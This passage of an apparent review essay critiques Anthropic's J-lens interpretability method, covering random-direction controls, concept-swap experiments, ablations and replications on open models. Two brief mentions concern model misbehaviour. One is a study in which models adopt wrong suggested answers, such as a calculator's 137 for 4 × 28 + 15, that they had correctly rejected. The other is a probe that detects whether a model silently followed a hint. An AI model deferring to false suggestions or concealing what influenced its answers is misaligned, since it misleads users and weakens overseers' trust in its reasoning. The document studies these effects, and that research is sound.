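The small shares of variance are close to what unrelated directions could produce. In 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would explain between 5% and 6% of a vector's squared length, and in 8,192 dimensions about 3%. A useful further control would be to split the same concept vectors with a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors and swap those parts.

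Equal perturbation lengths are right for comparing directions, but they change the relative lengths of the two parts. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector (√0.065 is about 0.25). Scaling both parts to the same length makes the J-space part nearly four times stronger relative to the remainder than in the original vector. The success rates therefore show which part has more effect per unit of length, not how much each contributes on a normal input.

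### What the definition guarantees

A more basic objection is that J-lens vectors must beat random directions at making a model say their own tokens, because that is how the method defines them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a J-lens vector is exactly the steepest first-order steering direction for its token, averaged over contexts. For a small step of length α along a unit direction w, the average change in the token's score is

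α·(v·w)

This is largest, at α‖v‖, when w points along v. For an isotropic random direction, it has mean zero and standard deviation α‖v‖/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the J-lens direction is therefore 64 standard deviations above the random average. The same is true of an untrained network, so this comparison provides no evidence that the network has learned anything.

The objection also affects the naming experiment. The pursuit makes the remainder nearly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors it has selected. If the vector for the concept's own name is among them, v·w is close to zero for the remainder, so to first order the remainder has almost no average effect on that token's score. The 5% success rate then follows largely from how the remainder is constructed. The experiment can still detect effects that the first-order average misses, which may come from larger steps or particular contexts,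 but its outcome is much less surprising than it seems.

The two-step questions are a better test because the model has to produce a different token from the one that defines the direction. The J-lens vector for "ant" is a direction for saying "ant", so its definition doesn't guarantee that inserting it will make a model answer "6" when asked about legs.

### Intermediate concepts

For these tests, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. If the vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 5. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps with concepts from the same category succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet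 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might still contain some of the vector for "6". To check, the researchers swapped the answers' own vectors in different ranges of layers and compared the results with those from swapping the intermediate concepts. If the intermediate swap worked only because its vectors contained part of the answers' vectors, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network.

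The outside reviewer considers another explanation of how the model finds the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities and arrive at Paris in a single step, without first identifying France. Swapping France and swapping Paris should then work about equally well at the same layers. The reviewer considers this unlikely given Anthropic's result, but reports that the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the single-step explanation may be right for some questions.

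Arithmetic gives stronger evidence that the inserted vectors don't already contain the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 substantially raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of inserting 63 depended on which step it replaced, so its vector can't simply have contained the answer.

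The researchers also confirmed the order of the steps without the lens. They took the difference between average activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it to one layer at a time. Changing the first result affected the answer around layer 71, and changing the second did so around layer 79, close to where each had appeared in the lens.

Another test applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The lens had shown the original number words only weakly, so the model may represent small numbers along other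 directions or compute with them outside the J-space.

The probes in the second column of the table address another part of the objection. Their directions come from average activations, and their J-space parts changed the answer as often as the J-lens vectors did. The remainder of each direction still changed the answer in 28% of trials, and that rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates at their original values. They conclude that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. But holding those coordinates fixed also restores the original concept at every layer, which would oppose the swap even if the remainder could affect the answer by another route.

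### Removing the J-space

To test the J-space's role more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the 10 most active J-lens vectors at each position. They left out any vector whose token was among the model's 10 most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer. The strongest ablation, which covered the widest range of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. It had little effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. It impaired translation, summarisation and analogies much more.

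The researchers expected this pattern if the J-space supports flexible reasoning, but general damage could produce something similar. If damage leaves each step with a 90% chance of success, accuracy falls to 59% on a five-step task but only to 90% on a one-step classification. The researchers included a control with random directions for the medium-strength ablation, but did not state whether it removed the same length from the activations. In a separate test of how the model describes experiences, they matched the length of the perturbations, and the controls had little effect.

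Swapping vectors had a more selective effect with passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced the vector for Spanish with the one for French, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. Results were similar across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the lens for all these tasks, so its presence in a readout does not show that the model is using it for a given task.

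### Criticisms and results on open models

Several independent tests have used the method on open models. *JLence* reimplements it from scratch for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-2 models, and compares the computed Jacobian with the effects of small perturbations. The two agreed to within 1% to 2%, which validates the calculation but not the interpretation of the directions.

*Models Are Blind Outside the J-Space, NLAs Aren't* reports a replication on Llama-3.3-70B in which 200 Jacobian directions held 6.1% of the squared length of concept vectors. This figure is close to Anthropic's 6% to 7% only by coincidence, although the post treats it as a match. Anthropic chose 16 token vectors for each concept, while the replication used the same 200 leading directions for all concepts. The replication's result is still above chance, since 200 fixed random directions in Llama's 8,192 dimensions would hold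 2.4% on average.

The post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. The J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is consistent with Anthropic's results on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction. More unexpectedly, the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. The post did not test whether the J-lens finds intermediate concepts, the lens's main purpose, and GPT-2 may be too small to have many.

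The same post shows how token frequency can distort such scores. Keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries seemed to make the J-lens better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But the trimmed J-lens's top predictions over 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all common fillers such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept mostly reflected outlier coordinates of a kind that can arise without any clear function.

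A commenter on the outside review also reported that a simpler baseline was hard to beat. The commenter used the J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and a method based only on word frequencies scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

Swaps can also fail outside a narrow range of layers. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), a model had to name the opposite of "undue". Replacing "undue" with "rural" made it answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At earlier layers the lens showed neither word, and at later layers information about the original word had already reached later tokens. For another pair of words, the swap worked at no layer, because one of them first appeared in the lens after the model had passed its information on.

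Erik Hoel has questioned whether the Jacobian adds enough to justify naming a space after it. As *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports, Hoel points out that by Anthropic's own account the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace after seeing the data. The causal comparisons between lenses partly answer the first point. On the second, Gurnee and colleagues call their own choice of the late boundary somewhat post hoc. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the outside reviewer also warns against reading too much into post hoc analyses, but thinks the J-lens has found something significant.

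Knowing which concepts are active may not reveal how a model combines them. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space in three models also binds concepts to their roles in a sentence. Intervening on the J-space did not change how the models assigned roles, although steering along the same directions affected what two of the models said about those roles. Positive controls showed that the experiment could detect a causal effect.

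The clearest counterexample is in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which studied how models respond to suggested answers, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). Models often adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In Llama, the J-space held none of the information that determined whether the model adopted the suggestion, and a test on Qwen gave the same result.

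Gurnee and colleagues could classify this decision as automatic, since they accept that many computations bypass the J-space. They suggest independence from the J-space as a possible definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, no task that bypasses the J-space could be evidence against their account. Testing the account would require predicting which tasks depend on the J-space, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to do this.
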